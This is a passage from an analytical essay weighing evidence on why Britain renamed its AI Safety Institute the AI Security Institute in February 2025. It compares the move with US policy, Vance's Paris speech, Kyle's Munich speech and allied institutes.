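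More than one of these can be true, because the remit, the name and the timing may each have a different explanation. For example, officials might have wanted for a year to keep the institute out of arguments about bias, chosen the word "security" because Republicans disliked "safety", and mentioned the change to the American embassy a few days ahead.

| Evidence | If agreed with Washington | If copied | If done for British reasons | What happened |
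|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about the name | Before 14 February | None needed | None needed | None on public record |
| Start of the change | After Trump's election | After Trump's election | Possibly earlier | Crime work by October 2024; first plans for the name unknown |
| American name | Similar, and soon after | No prediction | No prediction | Different, almost four months later |
| Wording | Phrases in common | American themes in British texts | Terms from earlier British texts | Some of each |
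| Loss of control | Gone, if Washington objected | Played down | Kept | Kept, and later expanded |
| Planned law on testing | Dropped or softened | Dropped or softened | Kept | Absent from the announcement, and still not passed |
| Other allies' institutes | Several change names | Those that most need American goodwill change | Few change | Most kept "safety" into late 2025 |

The lack of any record of talks is only weak evidence against coordination, since governments seldom publish such conversations. The date Britain began considering the new name would be better evidence. A British memo from the summer of 2024 proposing it would almost rule out imitation of Trump, but no such document is public.

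### January to June 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
| 31 January | The Federal Register publishes Trump's replacement order |
| 3 February | The British government still promises a law on testing |
| 8–9 February | Kyle says he does not expect Trump to oppose that law |
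| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris; Britain and the United States decline to sign the summit declaration |
| 13 February | Axios reports the British institute's new name |
| 14 February | Kyle announces it in Munich |
| 3 June | Lutnick announces the American centre's new name |

Britain could not have copied the American centre's new name, because Lutnick announced it almost four months after Britain announced its own in Munich. In February, Britain could have copied only what American politicians were saying.

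The Action Plan is evidence that Britain was changing course independently. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, wrote that the plan put innovation first and barely mentioned safety. Jackson saw the institute's new name as part of a friendlier attitude to business under Keir Starmer, who had become Prime Minister in July 2024. The plan came out a week before Trump took office, which supports this reading, but officials had known for ten weeks that he would be the next president. Jackson's account is also somewhat at odds with Labour's promise of a testing law, which would have made the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding.

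Axios first reported the new name on 13 February, two days after Vance's speech. It cited unnamed sources and had a prepared statement in which Kyle called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". By then the government had arranged for the institute to share a team with the Home Office and to work with a defence laboratory. Ministries rarely settle such arrangements in two days, so officials must have prepared most of the announcement before Vance spoke. The name could have been chosen after the speech, because a minister can change a title at the last minute.

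### What Vance and Kyle said

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's best and that America would be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said that American AI would stay free from "ideological bias" and would not become a tool of censorship, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

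He invited other governments to "follow that model, if it makes sense for your nations". He also warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and gave European Union laws on online content and data protection as examples. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he suggested, politicians should consider whether the rules would mainly protect that company from competitors.

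Vance said his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to the Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site. A foreign government could therefore have kept testing models for dangerous abilities without contradicting him.

Kyle's speech three days later resembled Vance's in a few places, most clearly when he said that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech". They had never done so, and he probably mentioned it because he thought somebody suspected otherwise. Many American Republicans suspected that government work on "safety" was a cover for censorship, and in Paris Vance had linked biased AI with threats to free speech. Britain has its own arguments about online speech, so Kyle may have been thinking of critics at home as well. Still, this phrase is the best evidence in the official texts that he had Washington in mind.

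Kyle may also have been responding to Vance when he left a law on AI testing out of his Munich speech on the Friday. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter issued that day, reports that Kyle had told The Times the weekend before that he was confident Trump would not oppose a British law requiring the top AI companies to submit models for testing before release. Vance gave his warning about foreign governments and American technology companies on the Tuesday, between the interview and the speech.

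Vance's warning may have made Kyle more cautious, though he may have had no bill ready to announce. Either way, the interview is some evidence against the theory that the two governments had worked out a common position. If Kyle had discussed his plans in detail with Trump's officials, he would have had less reason to be so confident about the kind of law Vance was about to attack.

Vance and Kyle differed on the risks. Vance treated worry about safety as a distraction from building power plants and chip factories. Kyle said that "security and innovation go hand in hand", because businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, and he called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic". This counts as evidence that Britain followed its own priorities, but it could still have been copying Washington. Vance had complained about regulation and political bias, and employing scientists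 to study how AI might escape human control involved neither.

The institute also edited its website. According to Transformer, Politico found that the institute had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in its reasons for testing models, and had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare". It had also replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reports that Politico matched several of these changes to themes in Vance's speech.

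The removal of "unequal outcomes" fits Washington's position most closely, given the administration's hostility to diversity programmes. But an institute that stops working on bias has no reason to keep that phrase anyway. "Societal resilience" is close to the "social destabilisation" that the institute's staff were already studying in October 2024. The removal of "public accountability" is harder to explain by a change of remit, but it has no obvious parallel in Vance's speech either.

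### The refusal in Paris

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration made the renaming look like part of a pattern. The declaration, titled Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, included among its priorities AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that China, France, India and Canada signed it.

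The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security. American officials reportedly disliked the wording about "sustainable and inclusive" AI. If both accounts are right, Britain wanted more in the text about national security, while the United States wanted less about social and environmental aims.

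Britain's other decisions at the summit partly support its account. It signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability, according to a government statement quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. If Britain had only wanted to match the Americans, it would have had a reason to avoid the sustainability agreement.

Downing Street denied any connection with the American refusal. "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). When journalists asked whether Britain had followed the American lead, Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". A government source also denied that Britain was trying to curry favour with Washington, Silicon UK reported.

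The claim of ignorance by Starmer's spokesperson is hard to take at face value. The American objections had become public by Monday 10 February, when Kyle told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" over the declaration. City AM reported that in the same interview he called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had given no official reason, which was true that day, according to Reuters.

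All these denials concern the declaration. Officials made them on 11 February, two days before Axios reported the new name, so they are not evidence of why Kyle renamed the institute. No similar denial about the name is known. Kyle told the Munich audience that the change "brings us into line with what most people would expect" of such an institute. He repeated this reason in his letter to Onwurah, referring to "public expectations", but cited no survey. He mentioned American companies and unnamed allies in the speech and in the statement to Parliament, but did not mention the American government in either or in the letter.

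Both decisions involved the word "security". When Downing Street explained the refusal, it referred to Britain's policy on "opportunity and security". It was therefore already using "security" as its main term on the day Vance spoke, which is consistent with officials having planned the renaming before the summit.

### Is there any record of an agreement?

No known parliamentary answer, released document or interview shows that British officials discussed the name with the Americans before 14 February. Nor does any known source date the first plans for it. Axios' sources revealed the name a day early, but Axios did not report where the idea came from.

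A detailed agreement is unlikely, because American officials had not yet decided what to do with their own institute and were in a poor position to negotiate over the title of Britain's. The American institute's director left on 5 February, and the administration kept the institute's staff away from Paris. In the week after Kyle's speech, Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported that the administration was about to gut the institute. In late May, American officials planned to keep "safety" in their institute's name, which also suggests that the two governments had not jointly decided to drop the word.

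Less formal contact is more plausible. A British diplomat could have told the White House about the new name as a courtesy, or an American official could have remarked over dinner that "safety" had become an unhelpful word. Either would count as coordination under a broad definition but might leave no public record.

The nearest thing to evidence that Britain and the United States acted together on names concerns the international network of institutes. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published in November 2025, Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, wrote that the two countries had suggested renaming the network and that the proposal was rejected, but did not say when they made it. A few weeks after the paper was published, the members replaced "safety" with "measurement" in the network's title.

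If Rachovitsa is right, the two governments were cooperating on vocabulary at some point before that November. But they would also have wanted "safety" out of the name of a body they shared if each had dropped the word for its own reasons. Their joint action on the network is therefore little evidence of how the British renaming began.

### What journalists inferred

In most early coverage, journalists saw Trump's influence. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) opened by claiming that the Trump administration's support for the AI industry was "winning over international allies", and presented Britain as reshaping its strategy to align better with the United States. Meyer wrote in Fortune that the institute's revised mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Transformer interpreted the new name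 primarily as Britain "attempting to suck up to Trump".

The outlets inferred this from the timing, the refusal in Paris and the similar language. None quoted an official saying that Britain had acted to please Washington. Bloomberg and Fortune published their first versions on 13 February, the day before Kyle spoke in Munich. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI "running amok", but Kyle's speech contradicted this. The error matters to the argument about lockstep because it made the new institute seem closer to Vance's outlook than it was.

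Transformer's account is more persuasive because it separates what prompted the renaming from the underlying reason for it. It attributes the renaming mostly to the American election, but argues that support for such a change had been growing for a year. People worried about catastrophic risks had found that combining them with bias made agreement harder, because Republicans would block a whole package over the part they disliked. On this view, Britain gave its research on extreme risks a name less likely to provoke Republicans and left out bias, the subject they objected to most.

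Britain may have borrowed American vocabulary to protect research it already wanted, which would mean it both copied Washington and followed its own priorities. The British institute's later work fits this explanation well, since research on loss of control grew and research on bias stopped. But nobody involved has confirmed the motive, and the institute might have expanded its work on loss of control under any name because AI agents became more capable.

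Kyle and Hogarth instead claimed continuity. They have a good case on the remit, because its shift towards crime and away from bias began before the 2024 election.

Continuity explains the name much less well. If the institute had always concentrated on security, Kyle could have renamed it when he took office in July 2024, so its priorities do not explain why he waited until the week of the Paris summit. The Munich conference partly explains the timing, because a security conference was an obvious place to announce an institute with "security" in its title. But he could equally have chosen the conference because Americans would be listening.

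Many governments faced other pressures that winter. Tech Brew left open whether they were acting on American cues, but noted that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn leaders' attention to competition with China. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek near the start of his speech. At the same time, the European Commission was retreating from some of its plans, including liability rules that would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. According to Jackson, it planned to withdraw 37 proposals on AI and other subjects.

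Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, told the Financial Times that the aim was to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive, not to give in to Vance. The EU had signed the Paris declaration, so it was not following the Americans in everything. Its retreat suggests that a government could move closer to Washington's position because it feared falling behind economically. It could also mean that American pressure influenced both Brussels and London, and Virkkunen had the same reason as Starmer's spokesman to deny it.

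### Other countries kept "safety"

Few American allies dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, though several might have been expected to if Washington had pressed them. Nine months after the Munich speech, Rachovitsa still listed Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India among the countries with AI safety institutes. Australia founded its institute later, when both Britain and the United States had dropped the word, and still named it the Australian AI Safety Institute.

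France is a special case because its institute has *sécurité* in its title, which can mean either safety or security. The Center for AI Policy observed that English is one of the few languages with separate words for the two ideas, and that Chinese uses *ānquán* for both. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" would therefore be hard to express in French or Chinese.

South Korea's institute defended the term "safety". Its director said, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear," which Rachovitsa quotes as a response to the tensions over British and American policy.

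The comparison is good evidence that there was no general American campaign about names, or at least no successful one. No demand that an ally rename its institute has become public. The administration pressed allies on matters with more practical weight. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes arguments about European regulation, access to American models and the AI supply chain, and quotes Trump criticising British energy policy. A spokesman for the European Commission said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", although the EU had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals. An ally could evidently keep laws the White House disliked and still sign agreements with it.

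Britain therefore had a choice, but it also had more to lose than the others. Rachovitsa described its institute as the only well-resourced one and the leader in arranging access to companies' models. Almost all the models that mattered were American, so Britain had an unusually strong motive to avoid offending Washington. Institutes that mostly wrote guidance or tested open models could more safely ignore American opinion of their names. Britain changed its institute's name while most others kept theirs, which is equally consistent with imitation by the ally with the most at stake and with a purely British decision.

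According to Rachovitsa, the American centre did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises run by the international network of AI safety institutes, while the British institute helped to lead both. Britain may have copied some of the American language, but it did not follow the United States out of the joint work.

### Did Washington borrow from Britain?

Britain announced its change first, so if either government copied the other, Washington might have copied Britain. Kyle and Lutnick both gave priority to weapons and hacking, and both ordered tests of foreign models. An American official who wanted to keep the institute but drop the politics of "safety" could have used the British change as an example.

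Members of Congress were considering a title without "safety" before Kyle chose the British institute's new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a bill in 2024 to create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and a House committee approved it that year, according to Axios. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* described this as a renaming of the existing American institute.

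Obernolte's list of serious risks was also close to Kyle's. In remarks that Transformer reported on the day of the Munich speech, he asked whether a language model could help someone build a biological weapon, commit cyber theft or fraud, or hack in a way that endangered national security. He called these the "highest-level existential risk".

The differences between the announcements are also evidence against Washington having copied Britain. Lutnick left out fraud and child abuse, the most distinctive items on Kyle's list, and did not put "security" in the centre's name. MLex, a regulatory news service, saw the American renaming as a sign of Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they associated with burdensome rules. That domestic motive would have applied whatever Britain had done.

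The list of risks shared by the two announcements most likely predates both renamings. Kelly had put national security first in June 2024, and that autumn the two institutes tested the same American models for hacking ability and knowledge of biology. Kyle and Lutnick could each draw on their own institute's work for the list when they wrote their announcements.
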